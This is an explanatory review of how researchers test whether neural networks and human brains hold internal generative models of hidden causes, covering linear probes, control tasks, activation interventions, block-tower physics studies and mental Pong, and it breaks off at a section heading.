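# Detecting internal generative models of latent causes in neural networks: what behavioural and structural tests can show

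## What an internal generative model is and what would count as finding one

An internal generative model is a representation, inside a brain or a machine, of how unobserved causes produce observations. Many cognitive scientists think people use such models to understand the world. With one, a person can predict what will happen next, work out what has just happened, and imagine how things might have gone otherwise. Researchers are trying to find out whether artificial neural networks learn anything similar during training. This is difficult because a system without such a model can still give the right answers.

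The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its classic statement in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He described reasoning as three steps. A person translates an outside process into symbols, infers other symbols from them, and translates the result back into a claim about the world. In this way an engineer can learn that a bridge will bear a train before building it. Craik thought some machines did the same, and he supposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out several actions in the model and react to a danger before meeting it.

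For Craik, a model shares the "relation-structure" of the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects under consideration. It need not look like the process. His main example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. According to the Science Museum's entry *Model to Demonstrate Combination of Tidal Constituents, 1872*, observers recorded the tides at a port with a gauge, analysts split the record into simple oscillations, and an operator adjusted the pulleys to imitate them. The machine then added the oscillations together. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, point out that its structure does not resemble the earth, the moon and the tides. The later theory of mental models, which Johnson-Laird helped to found, also requires a model's structure to match the structure of the situation as far as possible.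 Kelvin's machine lacks that match, so anyone who wanted to know the tides under a heavier moon would have to work out new pulley settings by some other means.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, gave the hypothesis its modern form. They contrasted pattern recognition, where learning means finding features that predict a label or a reward, with model-building, where learning means constructing a causal account of the world and using it to explain, imagine and plan. They argued that human thought is fundamentally model-building and that this starts early, since infants already expect objects to persist and to be solid. Some of the support comes from people's judgments about causes. *Causal Judgment in the Wild* (2022) reports that Gerstenberg and colleagues could reproduce these judgments for simple physical events by assuming that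 people run a physics engine (a program that calculates how objects move) on alternatives to what happened.

The hypothesis has critics. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, a 2023 review, collects systematic errors that people make even in familiar settings. For instance, they overestimate how much an object's mass affects how fast it falls, including when they can handle the objects. These errors are evidence against an accurate simulator in the head, but weaker evidence against a model as such, because a model can contain wrong laws. *When it all falls down*, a 2020 paper on intuitive physics, describes the "mental physics engine" as applying a simplified set of physical laws. But a theorist who can choose the laws freely can fit a great many errors, so this defence makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

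### A ball behind a screen

In statistics, a generative model assigns probabilities to observations by modelling the latent causes that might have produced them. For an observation x and latent causes z, the model specifies p(z), the probability of each state of the causes before any observation, and p(x|z), the probability of each observation given those causes. The product p(z)p(x|z) is the joint probability of the causes and the observation. If the causes change over time, the model also needs a transition rule, p(zₜ₊₁|zₜ). A discriminative model gives p(z|x), the probability of the causes given the observation, directly and cannot by itself generate new observations.

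Suppose a ball rolls along a floor at 1 metre per second and passes behind a screen 2 metres wide. The observation x is what a camera records. The latent state z includes the ball's position and speed, and whether a strip of carpet lies behind the screen.

*Prediction* means running the model forward. On a bare floor the ball should reappear after 2 seconds.

*Inference* works backwards from effects to causes. Suppose the ball takes 4 seconds, 10% of such floors have carpet, and a delay like this happens 80% of the time with carpet and 1% without. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of carpet as (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.90.

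An *intervention* sets part of the world from outside. Suppose someone behind the screen catches the ball and rolls it out at the four-second mark, regardless of the floor. The ball is just as late as before, but an observer who knows this happened learns nothing about the floor, so the probability of carpet stays at 0.1. If a generative model's parts match the causes, it can handle the intervention by overwriting the ball's motion, leaving the rest unchanged, and running forward. Relying only on the correlation between lateness and carpet would give the wrong probability.

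A *counterfactual* concerns one particular event. This ball took 4 seconds with nobody interfering, and we can ask whether it would have come out on time on a bare floor. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, a 2026 paper, describes the general method as keeping the actual case, changing one element and following the consequences. For this ball, we keep its entry speed, remove the carpet and run the model again, which gives 2 seconds.

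Interventions and counterfactuals both require z to represent real causes, which the formula p(z)p(x|z) does not guarantee. Let v be the ball's speed and r the roughness of the floor, each in standardised units, varying independently along the same bell curve. Define a = (v + r)/√2 and b = (v − r)/√2. These also vary independently along that bell curve, and together they carry the same information as v and r. A model written in terms of a and b therefore gives every possible video the same probability as one written in terms of v and r, so no amount of passively collected video can distinguish between them. But laying a carpet changes only r in the first model, while it changes both a and b in the second. A latent variable can therefore help describe the data without corresponding to any single thing a person could change.

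Lake and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that "not every generative model is also causal". They call a generative model causal only if its steps resemble, at an abstract level, the way the data really arise. Their example of a non-causal one is the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to turn short codes of random numbers into images. It can produce convincing handwritten digits by steps that have very little to do with moving a pen, so realistic output is weak evidence for a causal model.

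### Simulation and direct mapping

Two different computations can give the answer "2 seconds". A simulation moves the ball forward 10 centimetres for every tenth of a second and checks after each step whether it has passed the edge of the screen, which happens after twenty steps. A direct mapping computes the time without representing the ball at any point in between. It either divides the screen's width by the ball's speed or applies some learned function from the first frames of video to the time of reappearance.

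The simulation and the direct mapping always give the same answer on a bare floor, but they differ when the situation changes. If there is a wall halfway along, the simulation needs one extra rule about collisions, whereas the direct mapping needs a new formula or more training. They also differ internally. One second in, the simulation contains a state that corresponds to a ball 1 metre behind the screen, which a researcher can look for.

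People may well do both. Lake and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to predict the results of slow model-based inference and skip the intermediate steps, and *When it all falls down* leaves open whether physical prediction in people relies on simulation, rules or a mixture. This makes behaviour hard to interpret even in people, for whom the hypothesis was first proposed. The problem is worse for machines. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. It would never make a mistake, but they see little use in saying that it has a model of the game.

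### Reading a network's activations

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes on the result, usually after a non-linear step such as replacing negative values with zero. The numbers that the units pass on for a particular input are the network's activations. Training usually starts from random weights. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the network's error would change with each weight, and many small adjustments to the weights then reduce the error. Nobody assigns meanings to the activations during training, so finding out what they represent takes research.

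Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each item in a sequence (such as a piece of a word or a move in a game) into a list of numbers, and each layer revises that list using the lists for earlier items. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every possible next item.

The most common tool for examining activations is the linear probe. Researchers record the activations h for many inputs on which they know the true value of some quantity, such as the position of the hidden ball. They then fit a weighted sum, ŷ = w·h + b, to predict that quantity, and test it on held-out inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. For continuous quantities, the usual score is R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. For example, if the ball is at 1, 2, 3 and 4 decimetres in four test clips and the probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5,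 the squared errors add up to 0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5. Guessing the average, 2.5, every time would give a total of 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5, so R² = 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. A probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

A probe can score highly for several reasons even if the network has no model of anything. One is that the probe picks up something correlated with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may detect individual words in the activations and derive "noun" or "verb" from them. In the ball example, the most likely correlate is elapsed time, since a ball that vanished long ago will usually have travelled further.

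The probe may also learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this. Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a language network that represents each word of a sentence as a vector, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have encoded these arbitrary tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

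| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are nearly indistinguishable on the real task. But the large non-linear probe does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right, which is reason to doubt that linearity is a sufficient safeguard. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may arise because the word's identity is easier to access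 there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of these controls. A word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation and the task hardly resembles language. This objection seems right, and it means that selectivity shows only how far a probe could have memorised labels word by word. Other shortcuts need other controls, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a good example of one. The probes there predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when the researchers transplant them. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. The researchers therefore shuffled the true labels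 among states at the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 real probes in the layers they focused on beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. The equivalent for the hidden ball would be to shuffle the ball's positions among clips in which it vanished equally long ago.

Controls of this sort don't show whether the network *uses* the information. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical network whose activations fall into two halves. One half contains a faithful picture of the world, but the later layers take input only from the other half. A probe would find the picture even though it had no effect on the network's output. With thousands of activations, some weighted sum will probably match some simple fact about the world, even if the network doesn't use it.

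Real networks do behave like this. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. These networks process an image as a set of patches, each with its own list of activations. In the final layer, a probe could read the count very accurately from the patches that contained objects, but replacing the activations there no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but replacing the activations flipped the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divided the features a probe relied on into those that also influenced a language model's output and those that did not. Deleting the first group flipped the output much more often than deleting the same number of features from the second.

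### Three grades of evidence

Evidence for an internal model can therefore be of three grades, which the example of the ball illustrates for a network that predicts the next video frame.

The weakest evidence is behavioural. The network makes the ball reappear at the right moment, perhaps even for speeds and screen widths it wasn't trained on. Success on unfamiliar cases rules out many crude shortcuts, but not all of them. A later section discusses the argument that a large enough lookup table could pass any finite test.

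Decoding gives stronger evidence of an internal generative model. If a probe can recover a ball's position from the network's activations while the ball is out of sight, and suitable controls cannot, there is reason to think the activations contain that information in an accessible form, though the network may not use it.

The strongest test is to intervene on the network's activations. Researchers shift the activations so that the decoded position moves half a metre forward. If the network relies on that position, its output should show a ball travelling at 1 metre per second reappearing half a second early. A shift of the same size in a random direction should have no such effect. Unlike the hand behind the screen, which changes the ball itself, this intervention changes only the network's record of the ball. The experiments on the board game Othello, described later, did the same with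 the state of a board.

Intervention has weaknesses too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* points out that replacing activations can show which parts of a network influence the answer without showing whether they carry reliable information about the task or merely pass on intermediate signals. This is a reason to predict the specific change in advance, as with the half second, rather than accept any change. A failed intervention is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues note that the layers of a transformer share a running store of information that many of them may read and rewrite, so an edit may have to reach several layers at once to work.

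### A definition of "world model"

Li and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper because researchers were arguing about world models while using the term to mean different things. They define a world model as a simplified structural image of the process that generates the data, and they require that a simple function can read it from the network's activations. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room, the network receives camera images, and the world model is the robot's place on a floor plan.

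In symbols, W is the world and an observation function α turns it into input data X. The network maps X to outputs Y in two stages: f₁ takes the input to the activations Z, and f₂ takes the activations to the output. A world model is a space M with two further functions. One, φ₁, simplifies the world directly into M, as a surveyor would in drawing the floor plan. The other, g, reads M from the activations. The requirement is that both routes from the world arrive at the same place:

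φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions fixed beforehand. Otherwise almost any network would qualify, because g could be complicated enough to construct the model by itself. Typically g is linear, which makes it a linear probe. In practice the equality need only hold approximately, and a rough fit suggests that the network mixes a world model with heuristics.

Even so, the definition admits trivial cases, and Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. "Nontrivial" is their general word for what survives.

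A world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function could read it from the raw input. Suppose a video shows a ball as a single bright pixel on a black background, at position x₁ in the first frame and x₂ in the second, and a screen hides it from the third frame on. At constant speed, its position in the fifth frame is x₂ + 3(x₂ − x₁) = 4x₂ − 3x₁. Both x₁ and x₂ are weighted sums of pixel values, with each pixel weighted by its place in the row. A linear probe on the raw video would therefore locate the hidden ball perfectly, so a linear probe that located it from a network's activations would be no evidence that the network had learned a world model. If the ball bounces off a wall behind the screen, the weighted sum no longer works. Li and colleagues note that simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of facts such as which capital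 belongs to which country, so they want more work before anyone concludes that a language model learned its linear map of the world's geography.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output. This excludes networks whose task already demands the model. If researchers train a network to report the ball's hidden position, finding that position one layer earlier is no surprise. A network that predicts the next frame is a better subject, because while the ball is well behind the screen the correct next frame shows only the screen. (Other writers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a separate idea.)

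A world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the network's output, which excludes information that the network encodes but does not use. Formally, h extracts an aspect A from the output, and a function φ₂ must compute the same aspect from M, so that h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text. The neuron determined the sentiment but not which character came next. A world model that determined the entire output would be "causally complete", which Li and colleagues think is unlikely ever to be found in a system like ChatGPT.

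The definition covers less than a full generative model. It requires a representation of a state, but Li and colleagues deliberately left out any ability to simulate what happens to that state next. In the bouncing-ball version, a network could recalculate the hidden position at every frame from the two frames in which the ball was visible. It could then meet all these conditions without ever computing the ball's next position from its current one.

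## Falling block towers: people, a physics simulator and an image classifier

Simulation is central to one of the main theories of how people understand the physical world, although Li and colleagues' definition of a world model leaves it out. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the physics engines in video games. This engine starts from a three-dimensional description of a scene, including properties such as mass that people can't see directly, and simulates what happens next. Because people are unsure exactly where everything is, the engine runs several times from slightly different starting points and pools the results.

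In the main experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated from 1 to 7 whether each would fall. Each person rated every tower six times and saw the true outcome after each answer. This feedback taught them very little. Their answers did not improve with practice, and ten other people who got no feedback gave average ratings that correlated with theirs at 0.95. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

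To predict these ratings, Battaglia and colleagues added two kinds of noise to an existing physics program. One shifts each block's starting position at random, and the other applies small random forces, which represent things like a breeze or a bump. The best fit to people's ratings came from shifts of a fifth of the length of a block's shorter side and forces something like a light tap. The model's prediction is the proportion of blocks that fall, averaged over the runs.

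### From noisy runs to a graded judgment

Suppose a ten-block tower is barely balanced but would stand. A single run from the exact positions gives zero fallen blocks. Five noisy runs might topple 0, 6, 8, 3 and 0 blocks. That is 17 of the 50 blocks, so the model's answer is 0.34, which corresponds to a moderate suspicion that the tower will fall. Another five runs would give a somewhat different number.

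Battaglia and colleagues used this variation to estimate how many simulation runs a person averages. The standard deviation of an average of k runs is 1/√k times that of a single run, so if someone's repeated ratings of one tower spread half as widely as single runs do, that person is averaging about four. Their estimate was roughly three to seven. It may be too low, because carelessness in using the rating scale also adds to the spread.

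Noise also biases the model towards predicting falls, because a tower stands only if every joint holds. Suppose, for simplicity, that a tower has three joints that hold or fail independently. If the real tower stands, but each joint is close enough to its limit to hold in only 70% of noisy runs, the whole tower stands in 0.7³, or about 34%, of runs. If the real tower falls because one joint is past its limit, and that joint holds in only 30% of runs, the whole tower stands in 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%. The model therefore predicts that both towers will fall, and is wrong about the first.

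People, too, can mistake a stable tower for an unstable one. One tower in the set was so delicately balanced that it stood under exact physics, yet people rated it among the least stable. Across the 60 towers, the noisy simulator's answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.64 when the noise was removed. People judged correctly only about 66% of the time, so a model that is always right could not describe their judgments well.

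A high correlation on one task is not very strong evidence of simulation, because the model's two noise levels can be adjusted somewhat to fit the data. The follow-up experiments are more convincing. With the same noise settings, the simulator predicted the direction in which people expected a tower to fall to within 45 degrees for 89% of towers. In another experiment, colour marked some blocks as ten times as heavy as others. The model's correlation with people's stability judgments was 0.80, compared with 0.63 for a version that left out mass. In a third experiment, people imagined a bump to a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off it. After the researchers raised the random force to the strength of a bump, the model's correlation with these judgments was 0.89, compared with 0.68 when it left out obstacles fixed to the table.

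Battaglia and colleagues also tried to predict people's judgments without any physics, using learned combinations of features such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. These combinations did worse than the simulator in every experiment. But a few hand-picked features are a weak alternative to simulation, and a much stronger one appeared three years later.

### A network that learns from pictures

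Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, trained convolutional networks to predict directly from images whether block towers would fall. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image and combines their results over many layers. They generated 180,000 towers of two, three or four blocks in a game engine, recorded what happened to each, and kept about 12,000 for testing. Their best network, PhysNet, predicted correctly for 89% of the test towers and 67% of 493 real towers of painted wooden cubes. It did better than ten human volunteers on the generated images and about as well as them on the real ones.

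PhysNet also predicted where each block would be after one, two and four seconds. It computes all of these predictions from the initial image and does not use the blocks' positions at one second to calculate their positions at two seconds, so by the distinction drawn earlier it is still a direct mapping. Correct intermediate states in a system's output are therefore not enough to show that it simulates.

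Lerer and colleagues had reasons to think that PhysNet had done more than memorise examples of towers. When they covered parts of an image with a grey patch, the prediction changed most if the patch hid an unstable joint or a block that kept the tower up. Predicting from the ten most similar training images, as measured by the features of a network trained on ordinary photographs, gave only 60% accuracy. A PhysNet that had never seen four-block towers still classified 77% of them correctly, compared with 85% after training on all three heights.

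Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, then compared such networks with the simulator and with people. They trained two standard convolutional networks, the small LeNet and the larger AlexNet, on up to 200,000 images of four-block towers. One version of AlexNet had already learned to classify photographs. The simulator also received images, and a separate program inferred the blocks' positions from them.

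| Accuracy (%) | Four blocks, standing | Four blocks, falling | Three blocks | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.0 | 92.9 | 76.5 | 59.0 |
| Noisy simulator | 40.7 | 99.0 | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| LeNet, 200,000 images | 91.3 | 89.0 | 50.5 | 64.0 |
| AlexNet, photographs first, 200,000 images | 94.5 | 94.7 | 51.0 | 78.5 |
| AlexNet, photographs first, 1,000 images | 72.5 | 74.2 | 55.0 | 72.0 |

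Overall accuracy does not distinguish simulation from direct mapping, because the fully trained networks and the simulator without noise (94.2%) are both more accurate than people. Correlation with human judgments does not distinguish them well either. PhysNet's confidence correlated with people's at 0.69 on generated images, which Lake and colleagues noted is lower than Battaglia and colleagues' 0.92, but the two studies used different towers and people. When Zhang and colleagues tested people, the simulator and LeNet on the same images, the simulator matched people better than the fully trained LeNet did, though a LeNet trained on only 1,000 images came closer to people than the fully trained one.

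Lake and colleagues also object that PhysNet needed at least 100,000 scenes to learn to answer a single question about a narrow range of towers. The amount of training seems a poor way to decide between the two accounts, because the simulator needs none, since programmers wrote the laws of mechanics into it, and people come to the experiment with years of experience of objects. In any case, Zhang and colleagues' networks reached human accuracy with about 1,000 images.

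Transfer to new heights is more informative. People and the simulator did somewhat better with three blocks than with four, while the fully trained networks, which had seen only four-block towers, dropped to chance. PhysNet, after training on two and four blocks, correctly judged 84.5% of three-block towers. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the simulator's random push to suit the number of blocks, but gave the networks no similar help. The networks' failure is therefore evidence against classifiers with narrow training, but much weaker evidence against direct mapping in general.

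The pattern of errors best separates the accounts. People wrongly expected 62% of the standing towers to fall, but were right about 93% of the falling ones. The simulator made almost the same errors. The networks were about equally accurate on standing and falling towers, even after training on so few images that their overall accuracy was close to people's. Zhang and colleagues then built towers that stood but looked precarious. On the most deceptive of these, people and the simulator consistently predicted a fall, while LeNet correctly predicted that the tower would stand 93% of the time.

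The error pattern is good evidence that human judgments reflect physics plus uncertainty and that these particular networks are poor models of people, but it does not show that people reach their judgments step by step. Zhang and colleagues chose the simulator's noise to match people's accuracy and the pattern of their answers, but trained the networks on the true outcomes. A network trained on the noisy simulator's answers would presumably learn the same bias towards predicting a fall, while still computing each answer in one pass.

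### Errors that a simulator should not make

If people run simulations, some mistakes should be impossible, or at least very rare. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues looked for such mistakes in *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (2019). In one experiment, 100 people saw an unstable ten-block tower and chose which of four pictures showed how it would look after collapsing. The three wrong pictures were impossible, for example because a block was missing or had changed shape. A simulator has to keep track of every block, so it should rule these out easily. On average, people got 6.3 out of 14 right, where guessing would give 3.5.

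Some of these failures may count less against the simulation theory than they seem to. *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition* (2025) argues that mental simulation, like a video game, separates the physics of a scene from how it is drawn, so people could simulate a falling block without keeping track of its colour. But people did worst when a block had changed shape, with 0.38 correct out of 2, and shape affects how a tower falls. The theory's defenders would have to hold that people simulate the shapes but cannot use them to recognise the result.

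Another experiment used videos in which, for example, two balls roll down separate series of ramps. Sixty people saw the first two seconds and judged which ball would reach the ground first. On average they were right in 4.8 out of 12 cases, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had designed scenes in which the slower process looked likely to finish first, so the score doesn't measure how often people make this error in ordinary life. The scenes also lasted about ten seconds, whereas Battaglia and colleagues proposed their engine mainly for short-term predictions. Still, accumulated noise should move people's accuracy towards chance, and it is hard to see how it would move it below chance.

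The most discussed error is a conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, although this can't be true. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, showed people the start of a scene in which a pink ball drops towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flies towards it. On average, people gave a 37.4% chance that the ball would end up on the grass, but for the same scenes they gave a 44.7% chance that the cannonball would hit the ball *and* the ball would end up on the grass.

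Counting simulation runs cannproduce this answer. If the ball lands on the grass in five out of ten runs, the runs in which it is hit and lands on the grass are among those five. Two separate batches of runs might differ by chance, but the conjunction would not be more frequent on average. The gap was the same size, about 7 percentage points, across three wordings of the question in a further experiment with 180 people. It also appeared with block towers, where people thought it more likely that a tower would stay standing and a certain block was heavy (44.8%) than that the tower would stay standing (40.0%). *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* (2020) found the error in some new physical tasks but not in others.

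Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, make a broader case against the theory. They agree that something like simulation sometimes plays a role, but think it is a small part of how people reason about the physical world. One of their arguments is that simulation is often a bad method. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2019) give the example of a closed can half full of sand. To predict whether the sand stays in when someone shakes the can, a simulator would have to calculate the collisions of all the grains, whereas a person only needs to know that the can is closed. There is experimental evidence that people take such shortcuts. When a bouncing ball had to reach one region before another whatever path it took, people gave the right answer much earlier than a simulation model predicted.

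Davis and colleagues also argue that people's errors vary too much between tasks to come from a single engine. People do very badly when asked to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string, and many of their drawings have the wrong general shape. They are much more accurate when asked to place a bucket to catch the same weight. Defenders of the theory could reply that people use the engine only for the bucket task. That may be true, but defenders would then need to explain which tasks people use the engine for.

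Some evidence favours simulation. In a 1996 study by Schwartz and Black, people judged whether marks on two interlocking gears would meet when the gears turned. Someone who imagines the rotation should take longer when the gears have further to turn, while someone who compares distances along the rims should take about the same time whatever the angle. The response times largely fitted these predictions, and realistic drawings encouraged people to imagine the rotation, whereas schematic ones encouraged them to compare distances. Response times can therefore give behavioural evidence of stepwise computation that accuracy cannot. The results also suggest that the same people can use either method.

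### Partial simulation and mixtures

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, accept that the conjunction fallacy is real and try to explain it within the simulation theory. They propose that people save effort by simulating only the objects that seem relevant. A question about the cannonball hitting the ball makes the cannonball seem relevant, but a question that mentions only the ball and the grass might not, so people sometimes leave the cannonball out.

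Let H be the event that the cannonball hits the ball, G the event that the ball ends up on the grass, and s the probability that a person simulates the cannonball when the question does not mention it. The model gives

p(H and G) = p(H) p(G|H)

p(G) = s [p(H) p(G|H) + (1 − p(H)) p(G|not H)] + (1 − s) p(G|not H)

Suppose the ball starts above the hole. A hit has probability 0.8 and sends the ball onto the grass 90% of the time. Without a hit, the ball reaches the grass 5% of the time. The probability that the ball is hit and lands on the grass is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Full simulation gives 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73 for the grass alone, so there is no conjunction fallacy. But with s = 0.87, the answer for the grass alone is 0.87 × 0.73 + 0.13 × 0.05, or about 0.64, which is lower than the 0.72 for the conjunction.

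The value 0.87 best fitted the judgments of 60 people on 15 new scenes. The model also predicts where the error should disappear. If the ball starts well over the grass, it will probably land there anyway, and leaving out the cannonball does not make the grass seem unlikely. Across all 15 scenes, people rated the conjunction an average of 5.9 points lower than the single event, but in the four scenes most like the original ones they rated it 9 points higher. The model's predictions of this difference correlated with people's answers at 0.91, though it predicted little or no fallacy for two starting positions where people committed it.

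This explains the fallacy in the cannonball scenes well, but it supports simulation less than it may seem to. Bass and colleagues took the probabilities in their equations from the same people's ratings of p(H), p(G|H) and p(G|not H), not from a physics engine. The fit therefore supports the claim that people sometimes neglect the cannonball, but people who used rules and neglected it equally often would make the same errors. The explanation also does not extend in any obvious way to the block towers, where the extra question was about the weight of a block already in the tower.

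Ludwin-Peery and colleagues themselves suggest another defence, that people might combine their simulation runs in a biased way. The runs could then be coherent even if the final probabilities are not. Or people might simulate in some cases and use rules in others. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) takes this approach because simulation alone does not fully explain people's answers in demanding or unfamiliar conditions. Battaglia and colleagues had already allowed for something similar when a simulation would need too much time and precision.

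A mixture of simulation and rules is probably closer to the truth than either alone, given the examples of the gears and the bouncing ball. But a mixed account can explain any result after the fact by assigning successes to simulation and failures to rules, so to be testable it has to predict in advance when people will switch. People's flexibility isn't enough to establish that they simulate. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) points out that reasoning by rules could be about as general if the rules covered physical behaviour found in many situations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on intuitive physics finds no strong consensus on which framework is right.

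### Looking for mass in the brain

Behaviour leaves the question open, so researchers have also studied brain activity. Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019), in *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, used functional MRI, which tracks activity through changes in blood flow. They focused on areas in the parietal and frontal lobes that respond more when people judge which way a tower will fall than when they judge the colours of its blocks. They trained a linear classifier, essentially a linear probe, to predict from the pattern of activity whether a person was watching a light or a heavy object.

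In the first experiment, six people watched videos of objects weighing 45 or 90 grams splashing into water, dropping onto a pillow or sitting in the wind of a hairdryer. The classifier learned from two scenarios and was tested on the third. It was right 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. It could not have relied on the amount of movement in the videos, because heavy objects caused more movement in the water and on the pillow but did not move at all in front of the hairdryer. It also could not have relied on which button people pressed to answer, because the researchers swapped the buttons halfway through.

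Six other people sometimes judged an object's mass and sometimes its colour. The classifier could still detect mass with 61% accuracy while they were judging colour. It could not detect colour from the same areas. This makes it less likely that these areas simply represent whatever the task requires.

In the last experiment, 20 people watched objects slide down a ramp and predicted how far each would knock a small puck, without being asked about mass. The researchers used objects made of aluminium, cardboard, Lego or cork so that they could vary mass separately from friction. A classifier detected mass with 60% accuracy across changes of material, friction and the amount of movement. Across all three experiments, decoding was above chance in 31 of 32 people. The accuracies are modest and the first two groups were very small, but the result is hard to dismiss because it appeared in all three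 experiments.

These controls deal with many of the correlates that can mislead a probe, but decoding mass still does not show that a simulation is running. Schwettmann and colleagues describe mass as an *input* to a model of how things move, and other methods need the same input. For example, someone using the rule "heavy objects push the puck further" would have to represent mass. Mass also stays the same throughout the event, whereas a simulation should contain something that changes, such as the object's position after half a second and then after one second.

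Decoding predicted events comes closer to showing simulation. In a *Keynote Lecture*, Kanwisher (2025) reported that the same brain system represents whether two objects are in contact, citing Pramod and colleagues (2025). She also reported that researchers can use the activity patterns for collisions people see to decode collisions people predict, as one would expect if these areas run forward simulations. This suggests that the brain represents an expected collision much as it represents a real one. But a direct mapping from the first moments of a scene to "these will collide" could also activate that representation, without computing the positions in between. *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* (2022) proposes that these areas feed a forward simulation, but leaves open how, "if at all", the brain carries one out.

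Brain scans also do not show whether people need these areas to make physical judgments. The Vision Sciences Society lists this as an open question in its description of the symposium *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines*. Answering it would require intervening on the areas themselves. Testing for simulation also requires measurements fast enough to follow an unseen object from moment to moment. Functional MRI is too slow for this, but recordings from monkeys' brains are fast enough.

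## Tracking a hidden ball: monkeys and recurrent networks

Researchers have used the same simple video game to look for simulation in behaviour, artificial networks and neurons. Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022), in *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, had people and monkeys play a version of Pong. A ball moves from left to right at constant speed, sometimes bouncing once off the top or bottom wall, and the player moves a paddle up or down the right-hand edge to meet it. A large rectangle hides the ball for the last 0.6 to 1.9 seconds, so the researchers call the game "mental Pong".

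The ball's position and velocity when it disappears determine the rest of its path, so a player can predict its height at the paddle either by tracking it while it is hidden or by mapping those starting values directly to the final height. Suppose the walls are at heights 0 and 20, and the ball disappears at height 14, 10 units from the paddle, moving right at 10 units per second and up at 8. A player who tracks the ball might update its height every tenth of a second, to 14.8, 15.6 and so on, reverse its vertical motion when it hits the top wall after 0.75 seconds, and arrive at 18. A player who uses a direct mapping could calculate that the ball would reach 14 + 8 = 22 if there were no wall, then subtract the extra 2 units from 20 to get 18.

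### Two hundred errors instead of one score

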